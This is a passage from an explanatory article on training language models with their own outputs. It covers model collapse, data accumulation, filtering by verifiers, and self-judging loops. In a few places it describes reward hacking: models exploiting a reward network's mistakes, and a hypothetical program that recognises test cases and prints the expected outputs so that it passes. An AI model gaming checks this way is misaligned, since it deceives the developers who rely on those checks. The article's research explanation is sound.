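Keeping all the data also makes the training set grow, so some of the benefit might come from its size. Gerstgrasser and colleagues consider a third case, in which the researcher discards all old data each time but generates a synthetic dataset as large as the accumulated one. The weights are then 1/i instead of 1/i², so the error grows without limit, but only as fast as the logarithm of n. For σ² = 1, d = 100 and T = 1,101, c is 0.1 and the errors are as follows.

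| Data used in each round | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 20 | Round 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest outputs only, fixed amount | 0.1 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 100 |
| Newest outputs only, growing amount | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.75 |
| Original data and all outputs | 0.1 | 0.125 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The original data make up only 5% of the accumulated set by round 20 and 0.1% by round 1,000, but the error hardly changes between those rounds.

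Gerstgrasser and colleagues found much the same with language models of 9 million to 125 million weights, trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. These stories count as original data here because they came from outside the loop. In each round, the latest model wrote a new collection of the same size, and the researchers trained a new model from scratch. When the new stories replaced the old ones, the loss on original test stories rose. It rose faster at a temperature of 0.3 than at 1.0, as expected, since a low temperature removes unlikely text. When the researchers added the new stories to the old ones instead, the loss stayed level or fell slightly. The slight fall isn't good evidence of self-improvement, because models with more data also trained for more steps. A larger, purely synthetic dataset slowed the rise in loss but didn't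 stop it.

Accumulation worked less well for images of faces, where the error still rose, though much more slowly than with replacement. The generated faces still varied in major features, such as apparent gender, but glasses and accessories seemed to disappear. A training loop can therefore lose rare details even when its overall error rises slowly.

The guarantee also depends on the type of model. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that, for a broader class of models, accumulation can prevent collapse even as the share of original data shrinks towards zero. The proof requires some standard statistical assumptions and a number of samples that grows slowly with the number of rounds. Without those assumptions, models can collapse arbitrarily quickly despite accumulation, though the paper's examples of this are artificial.

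Accumulation limits how much the error grows, but it does not make the model better than it was at the start. In the table, the first model, trained only on original data, always has the lowest error. With accumulation, later rounds raise that error by at most about 64%.

### When fresh data allows gains

Bakshi and Chakraborty (2026), in *From Collapse to Improvement*, give a general reason for this. They prove that if someone uses a model's outputs to estimate something about the world, an estimate from the original data alone can do at least as well, by common measures of error. This second estimate is the average of the first over all the outputs the model might have produced, which removes the noise from sampling them. The result also holds when the original data are reused alongside the outputs, because reusing them adds no new information.

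Like the data processing inequality, this theorem does not rule out gains from computation, because it shows only that such an estimate exists, and the developer's usual training method might not find it.

Fresh original data can produce real gains. Bakshi and Chakraborty study a simple model that learns how often each token follows a given context. In round t, the training set has n(t) samples. A share α(t) of them is new human text, and the rest comes from the previous model. If R(t) is the expected squared error after round t, then

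R(t) = [n(0)/n(t)] · R(0) + [(n(t) − 1)/n(t)] · (1 − α(t))² · R(t − 1).

Part of each model's error is new sampling error, which shrinks as the dataset grows. The rest is inherited from the previous model. Fresh data reduce this inherited error because the previous model supplies only a share 1 − α(t) of the samples.

If the dataset always has 1,000 samples, the formula gives the following long-run errors.

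| Share of fresh original data | Long-run error compared with the first model |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1 times |
| 90% | 1.01 times |
| 50% | 1.33 times |
| 10% | 5.2 times |
| 1% | 48 times |
| 0% | 1,000 times |

The last row shows complete collapse, in which only one token remains. No row is better than the first model, so a dataset that never grows doesn't allow improvement, even with some fresh data in every round. If the dataset keeps growing and the share of fresh data stays above a fixed minimum, the error approaches zero. The error still approaches zero if the share declines towards zero, as long as the share declines slowly and the dataset grows fast enough. For example, the share could fall in proportion to 1/t while the dataset grows in proportion to t².

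Improvement in every round is harder to guarantee. With 10% fresh data, their condition guarantees it if each dataset is slightly more than five times as large as the last. At that rate, the developer would need about 16 million times as many samples after ten rounds as at the start.

The gains in this model come from the fresh data. With 1,000 samples per round, 10% fresh data means 100 new human samples. A model trained on those 100 samples alone would have ten times the first model's error, compared with 5.2 times for the mixture. The synthetic samples help because they preserve some of what earlier models learned from human samples that the developer has since discarded. A developer who kept all the human samples would have 3,000 of them after 20 more rounds, and a model trained on those alone would have a third of the first model's error.

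Bakshi and Chakraborty also trained a small version of GPT-2, an early language model, on film plot summaries. When they used only synthetic summaries after the first round, perplexity rose into the tens of thousands. When summaries accumulated without fresh ones, the model's performance changed little. They report that the model did improve on a mixture that included fresh summaries, but they contradict themselves about which of two mixtures this was and how much fresh text it contained. The experiment therefore supports the general argument but doesn't establish what share of fresh text works.

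Developers who collect text from the internet often don't know which texts are synthetic. A detector can help by raising the share of human text. Suppose that 10% of the texts are human, and that the detector wrongly rejects 10% of those and wrongly accepts 20% of the synthetic ones. It then keeps 9 human and 18 synthetic texts out of every 100, which raises the human share from 10% to 33%. However, as a model's text becomes more like human text, even an ideal detector makes more mistakes, and a detector that guesses at random throws away half the data without raising the human share.

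These calculations suggest that a developer should keep all the original data, since discarding it has no statistical benefit, and should pay as much attention to the amount of fresh data as to its share. They don't yield a percentage that is safe for all loops. When several models learn from one another's outputs, a model collapses only if an unstable source feeds into it, directly or through other models, according to *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026).

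### Disagreements about what counts as collapse

Xie and Hu (2026) are much more pessimistic about mixtures. In *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, they write that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse, that larger models tend to make the problem worse, and that collapse is practically irreversible. But Schaeffer and colleagues consider the most widely discussed scenarios readily avoidable.

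Part of the disagreement is about what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer and colleagues examined 28 papers and found eight definitions. Some concern the model's error on real data, which must rise by any amount, rise catastrophically or grow without limit, depending on the definition. Others concern the model's outputs, which may lose variety, omit rare examples, blur distinct categories or include things absent from the real data. Under another definition, a model collapses if synthetic data change how quickly it improves with more data.

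In the table above, a mixture with 10% synthetic data ends up with an error 1% higher than the first model's. This is collapse by the definition that counts any increase, but few people would call such a model useless. Schaeffer and colleagues give a real example from image generation research, in which one model's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The researchers who ran the experiment considered this collapse, whereas Gerstgrasser and colleagues saw the same graph as evidence that accumulation avoids collapse.

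The same dispute applies to the OPT-125m experiment. Schaeffer and colleagues looked at an earlier version of the results, in which perplexity rose, fell again and settled at about 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. They argue that this is collapse in the sense that later models write things the first model never would, but not in the sense of unlimited error or lost rare content.

The disagreement is partly substantive, because the long-run effect of a small share of synthetic data depends on whether its source improves. A small share can do lasting harm if it always comes from the same flawed model. Suppose that 1% of every training set comes from a model that gives a false date for some event, and the other 99% comes from people. A model that reproduces the frequencies in its training data will give the false date some probability, however large the training set becomes. In Bakshi and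 Chakraborty's loop, this problem fades because each new model makes fewer mistakes than the last and replaces it as the source of synthetic data.

Schaeffer and colleagues also object to unrealistic experiments. Many prominent papers assume that developers delete all their data after each round and train only on the latest outputs. In practice, training sets have grown. Meta trained its first Llama model on 1.4 trillion tokens, the second on 2 trillion and the third on 15 trillion. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that a catastrophic failure of future models is unlikely, although they take the loss of rare content seriously. (Schaeffer was also one of the lead authors of the accumulation study, so the two papers are not independent opinions.)

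The objection that developers can avoid collapse by keeping human data is persuasive for models trained on the internet, where old human text remains available and people continue to write. It has less bearing on whether a model can improve by training on its own outputs, because avoiding collapse doesn't show that the synthetic data make the model any better.

### A model trained only on synthetic text

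Some models do very well after training only on synthetic text, which may seem to contradict all of this. In *It's All Training* (2026), researchers led by the company PleIAs created SYNTH, a dataset of almost 80 billion tokens, and used it to train new models with 56 million to 13 billion weights. For comparison, they trained two otherwise identical models with 600 million weights, one on Wikipedia and one on educational documents, and gave both some additional training in answering questions. The SYNTH model scored 16 to 17 percentage points higher than these two on multiple-choice tests and 11 to 14 points higher on open-ended ones.

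However, other models wrote the new models' training data. The researchers fine-tuned two helper models on outputs from an unnamed leading language model. One helper, based on Google's Gemma 3 with 12 billion weights, wrote questions about passages from 58,698 Wikipedia articles. The other wrote answers and the reasoning behind them. Another existing model, Qwen3 with 8 billion weights, helped with arithmetic. The new models' outputs never went back into the process, so this is distillation starting from human text, not a self-training loop.

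The researchers also had to work to keep the examples varied. When they prompted one large model with changing instructions, its questions fell into a narrow range of phrasings and formats, so they had a program randomly choose each question's type, difficulty, language and style, and the kind of user who might ask it. They also made a fifth of the examples end in a refusal, a correction or a cautious answer, so that the models wouldn't learn to answer everything confidently.

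The models still depend on the Wikipedia articles for facts. When asked about subjects from those articles, the largest model declined to answer 20% of the time, and 82% of its checkable claims were correct. For 600 other Wikipedia subjects, it declined 67% of the time, and only 62% of its checkable claims were correct. The helper models could turn one article into many useful exercises, but they couldn't supply reliable facts about subjects the articles didn't cover.

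## Keeping only outputs that pass an outside check

The OLMo-2 models that trained on their own unfiltered outputs got slightly worse. A developer can instead keep only the outputs that pass an outside check, as in the example of 17 × 24. The model makes several attempts at each of many problems, a program checks them, and the developer trains the model on the ones that pass. The developer then repeats the process with the updated model.

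### How a rare success becomes common

Suppose a model solves a problem in 5% of its attempts. The chance that 64 attempts all fail is 0.95^64, or about 4%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 96%. On average, about three of the 64 attempts succeed, and the model trains on those.

Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, describe the effect mathematically. Let p(y) be the probability that the model writes solution y before training, and let r(y) be 1 if the solution passes the check and 0 if it fails. Training on the passing attempts then aims at the new probabilities

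q(y) = p(y) · r(y) / P,

where P is the chance that an attempt passes. If P is 5%, the probability of every passing solution rises twentyfold. A correct solution that the model used to write 1% of the time should now appear 20% of the time, and the failing solutions should disappear. An ideal learner would go from 5% to 100% on this problem in one round. That is worth little in itself, because the developer already had the answer. The method is useful only if the model also gets better at problems it has not seen.

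The model can't learn from a problem it never solves, because multiplying a probability of zero by any number leaves zero. The same is true in practice if it succeeds very rarely, such as once in 10,000 attempts.

The formula also treats all passing solutions alike. If a solution reaches the right answer through bad reasoning, its probability rises twentyfold too.

### STaR and ReST-EM

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) built an early loop of this kind, *STaR* ("Self-Taught Reasoner"), using GPT-J, an open language model with 6 billion weights. They showed the model a few problems with written-out reasoning, then had it attempt each training problem once, writing its reasoning and an answer. They kept the reasoning if the answer was right. They then fine-tuned the original GPT-J on everything they had kept and used the resulting model to produce the next batch.

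One test was adding two numbers of up to five digits. At first the model got less than 1% of two-digit sums right and almost none of the longer ones. It improved in stages, doing poorly on sums of each length until it was good at sums one digit shorter. A model trained this way can therefore learn to solve problems that at first give it no correct answers to train on, if it can start with easier problems that need most of the same skills.

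Zelikman and colleagues found that when a model trained only on reasoning that had led it to correct answers, it eventually stopped solving new training problems, because it got no signal from the ones it failed. To fix this, they gave the model the right answer as a hint, had it write reasoning that led to that answer, and then trained it on that reasoning with the hint removed. With hints, accuracy on two-digit sums rose to 32% after one round. The full method reached 89.5% on all the sums after 16 rounds, compared with 76.3% for a model trained on 10,000 sums without reasoning.

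They also tried the method on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life, and GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems for schoolchildren. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Method | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J with examples of reasoning, no training | 36.6 | 3.1 |
| GPT-J trained on answers only | 60.0 | 5.8 |
| STaR without hints | 68.8 | 10.1 |
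| STaR with hints | 72.5 | 10.7 |

The loop without hints took 36 rounds to reach 10.1% on GSM8K, and by then it was training on only a quarter of the problems. Hints added another 8.5% of the training problems on CommonsenseQA but only 0.5% on GSM8K, perhaps because knowing the answer to a calculation doesn't help a model that can't do the steps. An even weaker model, GPT-2, could not begin to improve at addition.

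Multiple-choice questions also let bad reasoning through. Each CommonsenseQA question has five options, so a model that guesses is right one time in five. Suppose a model knows 40% of the answers and guesses the rest. It gets another 12% right by luck, so 12 of every 52 passing attempts, or 23%, contain reasoning that doesn't support the answer.

Singh and colleagues tested a similar loop, ReST-EM, on Google's much stronger PaLM 2 models. In each round, the model made 32 attempts at each of 7,500 competition mathematics problems, or 64 attempts at each of 2,342 introductory programming problems. The researchers kept at most ten correct solutions per problem so that easy problems would not dominate the training data. They too started each round of training from the original model, which preserved performance on other tests better than continuing from the previous round's model.

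In mathematics, the largest model scored 41% on test problems after the second round and 41.9% after the third. A single round with three times as many attempts gave 40.3%, so further rounds seem to have helped slightly more than extra data from the original model. But the researchers did not repeat these runs, and in another experiment the score fell slightly when they doubled the number of problems, so differences of about one point may be due to chance. In programming, most of the gain came in the first round, and test scores fell in the second. Scores on the training problems kept rising, which suggests that the model had begun to fit those problems in particular.

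The model also did better when trained on its own solutions than on human-written ones, in a comparison that used one solution to each of about 5,000 problems. The researchers suggest that this is because its own solutions are closer to the way it already writes.

The two teams disagree about how to get more training data from hard problems. Zelikman and colleagues found that sampling at temperatures of 0.5 or 0.7 made their models worse, because it produced more correct answers with wrong reasoning. Singh and colleagues got good results sampling at 0.7, but found in preliminary experiments that hints produced many correct answers with wrong reasoning. The difference may come from the models, since a smaller share of a stronger model's correct answers comes from luck.

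### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

STaR and ReST-EM generate a large batch of attempts and then retrain the model. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards does the same thing in much smaller steps, adjusting the weights a little after every few dozen problems, so the training data always come from a recent version of the model.

In the simplest form, the adjustment is the average over all attempts of

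r · ∇ log p(attempt),

where ∇ log p(attempt) is the direction in which to change the weights to make that attempt more likely. A failed attempt has a reward r of zero and drops out of the average. As Zelikman and colleagues point out, this is equivalent to filtering.

Most current versions also use the failures. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) use a method called group relative policy optimization. The model makes a group of attempts at the same problem, and each attempt gets an "advantage":

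advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

A positive advantage makes an attempt more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. For a group of 16 attempts, each with a reward of one or zero, the advantages are as follows.

| Correct attempts out of 16 | Advantage of each correct attempt | Advantage of each wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to reward | 0 |
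| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | none to penalise |

A single success among 16 attempts is reinforced most strongly. If no attempt succeeds, every reward equals the average and all the advantages are zero. (The standard deviation is also zero, so programs treat this as a special case.) Learning from failures therefore doesn't help with a task the model never solves, because a failure is informative only in comparison with a success.

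To save computing, some developers remove problems in advance if the model solves them too rarely or too often. *Leanabell-Prover* (2025), a project that trains models to write formal proofs, used only problems that the model had solved between 2 and 16 times in 32 attempts. This filter also excludes problems just beyond the model's abilities.

The method limits each update by capping the benefit from changing an attempt's probability too much at once and by penalising the model for moving away from a reference copy of itself. Guo and colleagues replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps, so the model could still move far from where it began over thousands of steps.

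### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used this method to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, starting from a pre-trained model that had not been fine-tuned on human examples of reasoning. DeepSeek instructed the model only to write its reasoning and then its answer, with markers around each.

The reward was the sum of two equally weighted parts, one for a correct answer and one for following this format. A program compared mathematical answers with known ones and ran code on test cases. The team avoided using a second neural network to score the reasoning because, in their experience, models learn to exploit such a network's mistakes during long training, a problem known as reward hacking.

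In each training step, the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 problems, or about 5.3 million attempts over 10,400 steps. Its average score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. When the researchers took the most common of 16 answers to each problem, the trained model scored 86.7%. Both scores after training are well above the average for human competitors.

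The model's answers also became much longer. It began to check its work, go back and try other approaches, although nobody had trained it on examples of this. Part of the improvement therefore came from doing more computation per answer. Accuracy jumped after step 8,200, when the developers raised the maximum answer length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens. Just allowing the original model longer answers would not have had the same effect, because the model also had to learn to use the extra length well.

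The starting model had already learned from a great deal of human work, though Guo and colleagues call their method "pure" reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the preprint version, describes a network of 671 billion weights trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books, including a lot of mathematics and code and many worked examples of reasoning. The developers did not deliberately add synthetic data, but some of the web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models, so the starting model may have learned from those too. According to the preprint, this training allowed the model to write plausible solutions, from which reinforcement learning could select the good ones.

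The small amount of information in the verdicts supports the same conclusion. Each verdict carries at most one bit, so 5.3 million verdicts carry less than one megabyte. The rest of what the model needed had to come from pre-training, the problems themselves, or the computation used in its attempts.

People also supplied most of the problems. The team's collection for the R1 models included 26,000 mathematics questions, 17,000 programming competition problems, 8,000 software bugs, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles, some of them computer-generated. The team left out mathematical proofs because proofs in ordinary language are hard to check automatically. The science questions had four to eight options, so a random guess would pass 12.5% to 25% of the time.

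Guo and colleagues conclude that the essentials are hard questions, a reliable checker and enough computing power. They expect machines to surpass people at any task that a checker can evaluate well. The conclusion fits their results, but the prediction omits the condition that the model must sometimes succeed. R1-Zero started at 15.6%, and a model that started at zero would have had a very different result. Whether the training gave R1-Zero new abilities or only made existing ones more reliable is a separate dispute.

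### When the check is biased or noisy

Answer keys contain mistakes and test cases miss bugs. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when a model keeps training on outputs that pass an imperfect check. Its theory, like the theory of accumulating data, concerns a linear model.

The checker has its own estimate of the correct weights, which Yi and colleagues call its knowledge centre. It accepts an output if the number is close enough to what this estimate predicts. The distance between the estimate and the true weights is the checker's bias. The model never receives the checker's estimate, but the decisions to accept or reject outputs still influence it. Suppose the model's outputs scatter around 13 and the checker accepts anything between 9 and 13. The accepted outputs lie below 13 on average, so the next model's estimate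 will be lower too.

A simplified version with one unknown number shows how this plays out over several rounds. Suppose the first model's estimate is right on average but has a variance of 1 because its original data were limited. Each round then halves the distance between the model's estimate and the checker's belief, and there are enough synthetic data to ignore sampling noise. If the checker's bias is Δ, the expected squared error after k rounds is

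(1/4)^k + (1 − (1/2)^k)² · Δ².

The first term is the random error inherited from the original data, which shrinks every round. The second is the error the checker introduces, which grows every round.

| Checker's squared bias | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.19 | 1.55 | 2 |
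| 4 | 1 | 1.25 | 2.31 | 3.08 | 4 |

With a perfect checker, the model keeps improving. With a small bias, it improves quickly and then gets slightly worse, but stays better than at the start. With a squared bias of 2, the first round helps and later rounds undo the gain. With a squared bias of 4, even the first round makes the model worse. In every case, the model ends up at the value the checker uses as correct.

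Yi and colleagues prove the general version of this result. Without a checker, each new model differs from the last only by sampling noise, which has no consistent direction. A checker moves the model towards the checker's own estimate of the truth in every round. If the number of accepted samples also keeps growing, the noise fades and the model converges to that estimate. A stricter checker makes convergence faster but does not change where the model ends up. Even with unlimited data, a single round closes only part of the distance to that estimate.

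One experiment tested this on an image generator that started with only 500 real images of handwritten digits. A second network, the checker, had learned to tell real digits from generated ones using 60,000 real images. In each round, the generator retrained on the 10% of its images that the checker rated most realistic. After 40 rounds, it scored 21.17 on a measure of distance from real images, where lower is better. A generator trained on all 60,000 real images scored 17.56. Without the check, the images deteriorated badly, and checkers that had seen fewer real images gave smaller gains or none. So most of the improvement came from real images that the checker had seen but the generator had not.

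In a second experiment, a language model with 135 million weights wrote summaries of news articles, and the researchers kept the one-eighth that shared the most words with human-written summaries. The model's test scores rose in the early rounds and then levelled off. Without the check, the scores did not really improve over 15 rounds.

The theory is about estimating fixed numbers, and Yi and colleagues distinguish it from reinforcement learning, which aims to maximise a reward. But the formula for filtering leads to a similar conclusion, that a checker's random mistakes slow the loop down but don't stop it. Suppose 5% of a model's attempts at some type of problem are correct, and the checker makes random mistakes, accepting 90% of correct attempts and 20% of wrong ones. For an ideal learner, each round multiplies the odds of a correct attempt by 0.9/0.2 = 4.5, so accuracy rises from 5% to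 19%, 52%, 83% and 96% over four rounds.

Now suppose that 1% of the model's attempts use a trick that gives a wrong result but always passes, such as a program that recognises the test cases and prints the expected outputs. Accuracy still rises to about 74% by the fifth round. But because the trick passes slightly more often than genuine solutions, its share keeps growing, and accuracy falls to 38% by round 20 and under 3% by round 50. Early gains are therefore poor evidence that a check is good enough to use for many rounds.

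### AlphaProof and formal proof

Mathematicians can write proofs in a formal language called Lean, in which a small program verifies every step. A proof that passes is correct unless that program has an error, which is very unlikely. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) presents AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system inspired by AlphaZero that uses Lean to check its proofs.

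AlphaProof has two networks. The first translates problems from ordinary language into Lean, and the second tries to prove them. It chooses each proof step based on the facts already proved and the current goal. The reward is 1 for a correct proof and 0 otherwise, according to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a textbook survey. The second network is a pre-trained language model that the developers fine-tuned on mathematics, code and Lean before reinforcement learning began, so AlphaProof, like R1-Zero, started from human text.

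Few problems are written in Lean, and translating them by hand is slow. The first network therefore translated about a million problems, from middle-school exercises to Olympiad questions, and AlphaProof later trained on 80 million formal problems, according to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026). Lean can check a proof, but not whether a formal statement means the same as the original question, so the lectures' claim that formal verification completely eliminates specious reasoning is true only of the proofs. A mistranslation hardly matters for training, since a proof of the mistranslated problem can still be checked, but it matters a lot to someone who wants the answer to the original question.

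When AlphaProof can't solve a problem at first, it generates many variants of it and runs a new round of reinforcement learning on only the variants and the original. It can solve some of the variants, and doing so can make the original solvable, just as short sums helped GPT-J with longer ones.

Google DeepMind (2024) announced that AlphaProof and a separate geometry system solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, equivalent to a silver medal. Reaching that score took several days of computation, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *An AI system could win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad* (2025), whereas human contestants have nine hours. Nature Asia (2025) reports that the AlphaProof team acknowledges limitations on other kinds of difficult problems.

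Later systems have gone further. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) lists one that reached gold-medal level at the 2025 Olympiad and two that each solved all 12 problems in the 2025 Putnam competition for university students. Two systems have written formal solutions to open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. These systems differ in design, and some combine several models and tools, so their results don't measure the effect of the training loop alone.

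In terms of Yi and colleagues' theory, a proof checker has no bias for the model to converge to. It accepts any valid proof, including proofs that no person has found, so it puts no practical limit on what a model could learn. The model is instead limited mainly by whether it ever finds a proof and whether it has suitable problems to practise on.

### Where good checks are missing

Most tasks have no equivalent of the proof checker Lean. Guo and colleagues name writing as a task for which a dependable reward is hard to construct. An essay has no answer key, and rules about length or vocabulary would reward any essay that followed them, good or bad.

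In other fields, a check exists but is slow or weak. R1's developers did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because each evaluation took so long, and they report that the model improved little over its predecessor on those tasks. Forecasts take even longer to check because the event has to happen first, and one outcome is weak evidence about the reasoning behind a forecast, since a guess on a question with even odds is right half the time. A developer can use past events instead, but only those that the model hasn't already read about. In experimental science, a test may take months and still give an ambiguous result. Multiple-choice science questions are easy to check, but they test what scientists already know.

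This would matter less if training on checkable problems also made models better at everything else. Some gains do carry over to related tasks. When Singh and colleagues trained PaLM 2 on mathematics, it also did better on a varied set of 23 reasoning tasks, at least when it wrote out its reasoning. Training it on programming led to slight gains on the same set. But all these tasks also have right answers, so the results don't show whether the gains extend to tasks without them.

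Guo and colleagues provide a more direct comparison because they measured DeepSeek-R1, the successor to R1-Zero, after each stage of its training. They first fine-tuned the starting model on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning. They then applied reinforcement learning to reasoning problems, fine-tuned the model on a broader mix of tasks, and finally used reinforcement learning with rewards for both reasoning and general helpfulness. The table compares results on two tests with checkable answers and two in which another language model picks which of two replies it prefers.

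| Stage just completed | Mathematics exam | Programming (LiveCodeBench) | Preference (AlpacaEval) | Preference (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readable examples | 59.0 | 57.5 | 50.1 | 77.0 |
| Reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0 | 63.5 | 55.8 | 73.2 |
| Fine-tuning on a broader mixture | 78.1 | 64.6 | 62.1 | 75.6 |
| Reinforcement learning with mixed rewards | 79.8 | 65.9 | 87.6 | 92.3 |

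Reinforcement learning on reasoning raised the mathematics score by 15 points and the programming score by 6. The judge's preference scores showed no clear gain, since one rose by about 6 points and the other fell by about 4. The large gains in preference scores came in the final stage, when the developers rewarded helpfulness directly.

The result comes from a single training run, and a judge's preferences are an imperfect measure of good writing or sound advice. Part of the rise in the mathematics score was a recovery, since R1-Zero had already reached 77.9% before the developers switched to readable examples. Still, the result gives little support to the idea that skill at checkable problems transfers by itself to everything else.

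The reward for helpfulness came from a separate network, which the developers had trained on 66,000 pairs of replies. They had used another DeepSeek model, not a person, to label the better reply in each pair. The developers used this reward only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because they found that longer training on it could lead to reward hacking.

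## Letting the model judge its own outputs

When a task has no outside check, such as an answer key or a proof checker, a developer can let the model judge its own outputs. A developer can try this on any task, but the model has the same gaps in its knowledge when it judges an output as when it writes one.

Letting a model judge its own outputs could work because judging an answer is sometimes easier than producing one. Finding the prime factors of 8,051 takes some searching, but checking that 83 and 97 are correct takes one multiplication. Solving a sudoku gets much harder as the grid grows, while checking a completed grid stays quick. Since the model's verdicts add no information about the world, any improvement has to come from the extra computation spent writing and checking many solutions.

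### The generation–verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how much a model could gain in this way before any training takes place. Let J(f) be the average quality of the ordinary outputs of a model f. The model scores each of its outputs, and a rule w turns the score into a weight, such as 1 for outputs above some threshold and 0 for the rest. The reweighted probability of output y is then proportional to f(y) · w(score of y). Writing f[w] for the reweighted model, the generation–verification gap is

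gap = J(f[w]) − J(f).

The formula for filtering by an outside check also applies when the model's own verdict replaces the checker's. Suppose a model answers half of all questions correctly, and as a judge it accepts 80% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. Of every 100 answers, it keeps 40 right and 30 wrong, so 57% of the kept answers are right, a gap of 7 percentage points over the unfiltered answers. If it accepted right and wrong answers equally often, the gap would be zero. If it accepted wrong answers more often than right ones, the gap would be negative, and training on the kept answers would make the model worse.

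A model that is already right 99% of the time cannot have a gap of more than one point. Song and colleagues therefore also calculate a relative gap, which divides the gain on each question by the distance to a perfect score. In the example, the relative gap is 7 points out of a possible 50, or 14%.

The researchers had each model write 128 answers to every question and judge each answer once. They used models that had only been pre-trained, since later fine-tuning might already have included some self-improvement. In one method, the model wrote out its reasoning and then gave a score out of ten. In another, the researchers compared the probabilities the model gave the words "Correct" and "Incorrect". The table shows results for one family of models on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

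| Size of Qwen-1.5 model | Ordinary accuracy | Gap, written reasoning | Relative gap, written reasoning | Gap, one-word verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 11.3 | −0.0 | −0.1 | −1.4 |
| 1.8B | 32.8 | 1.0 | 3.1 | 2.7 |
| 4B | 50.2 | 2.1 | 6.9 | 4.6 |
| 7B | 53.2 | 1.8 | 5.5 | 7.4 |
| 14B | 63.9 | 1.7 | 8.0 | −5.6 |
| 32B | 70.3 | 1.8 | 8.4 | −2.0 |
| 72B | 74.6 | 2.5 | 15.0 | 4.8 |

With written reasoning, the relative gap grows with pre-training compute. Song and colleagues describe the growth as monotonic, although in this table the 7B model falls slightly below the 4B one. The absolute gap shows no such trend, because a stronger model makes fewer mistakes, and those it does make are harder to spot. When one model judged another's outputs, a larger judge increased the gap and a larger writer reduced it.

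One-word verdicts were erratic. They would have made the 14B model almost six points worse, yet they improved the smallest Qwen-2 model, with 0.5 billion weights, by more than three points. That improvement is hard to reconcile with the researchers' conclusion that small models cannot improve themselves. Written scores had a different weakness, because the most common score was ten out of ten for every model the researchers examined. The two methods made partly different mistakes, so keeping only answers that passed both often gave a larger gap than either method alone.

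The type of task mattered as much as the size of the model. On Natural Questions, the test of factual knowledge, every gap was below one point and many were negative, even for a model that answered 41% of the questions correctly. Song and colleagues expected this, because a model that doesn't know a fact has no way to recognise it either. (They tested only one-word verdicts on these questions.)

On 288 four-by-four sudoku puzzles, most models had a gap near zero, although checking a completed grid is easy in theory. The exceptions were a few of the largest models. Qwen-2 72B solved 8.8% of the puzzles in ordinary attempts, and 25.8% of the solutions it accepted were right. Llama-3 70B, which is almost the same size, had a slightly negative gap. The researchers suggest that most models struggle to check these grids because their training data includes people checking arithmetic but rarely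 anyone checking a sudoku.

Song and colleagues then ran the whole loop on GSM8K, training Qwen-1.5 models with 7 to 72 billion weights on the answers each model had accepted. The gap shrank almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same rate for every size. When the 7B model gave one-word verdicts, its gap vanished after one round. In the first round, the two smaller models' accuracy rose by more than the gap, but only because they learned to write the answer in the format the test required.

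The loop also narrowed what the 7B model could do. Over the rounds, pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds, rose for small k but fell for large k. The fall at large k did not occur when the researchers selected answers with the true labels instead of the model's verdicts, but it did occur when a 72B model acted as judge. So the likely cause is that some wrong answers always pass an imperfect judge, and training makes them more common at the expense of rare correct ones.

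### Sharpening

*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) offers a theory of what such a loop does. It assumes the model has some measure of its own certainty, called a self-reward, and defines sharpening as any process that shifts the model towards responses with a higher self-reward. A perfectly sharpened model always gives the response with the highest self-reward. In most of the theory, the self-reward is the logarithm of the probability that the original model gives to the whole response.

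A model can need training to give its own most likely response because it writes one token at a time. Suppose a solution can begin in two ways, with probabilities of 60% and 40%. The first beginning leads to three equally likely endings, so each of those complete solutions has a probability of 20%. The second leads to one ending nine times out of ten, so that solution has a probability of 36%. Choosing the most likely token at each step produces one of the 20% solutions instead of the 36% one. Calculating the probability of any given response is easy, but finding the most likely one can take an impractical amount of computing when responses are long.

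The simplest sharpening method draws N responses to each prompt, keeps the one with the highest self-reward, and fine-tunes the model on the responses it has kept. This can succeed only if the best response turns up among the N. If its probability is 1%, 299 draws give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If its probability is one in a million, the same chance takes about three million draws. Huang and colleagues summarise this in a coverage coefficient,

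C = average over prompts of 1 / (probability of the best response),

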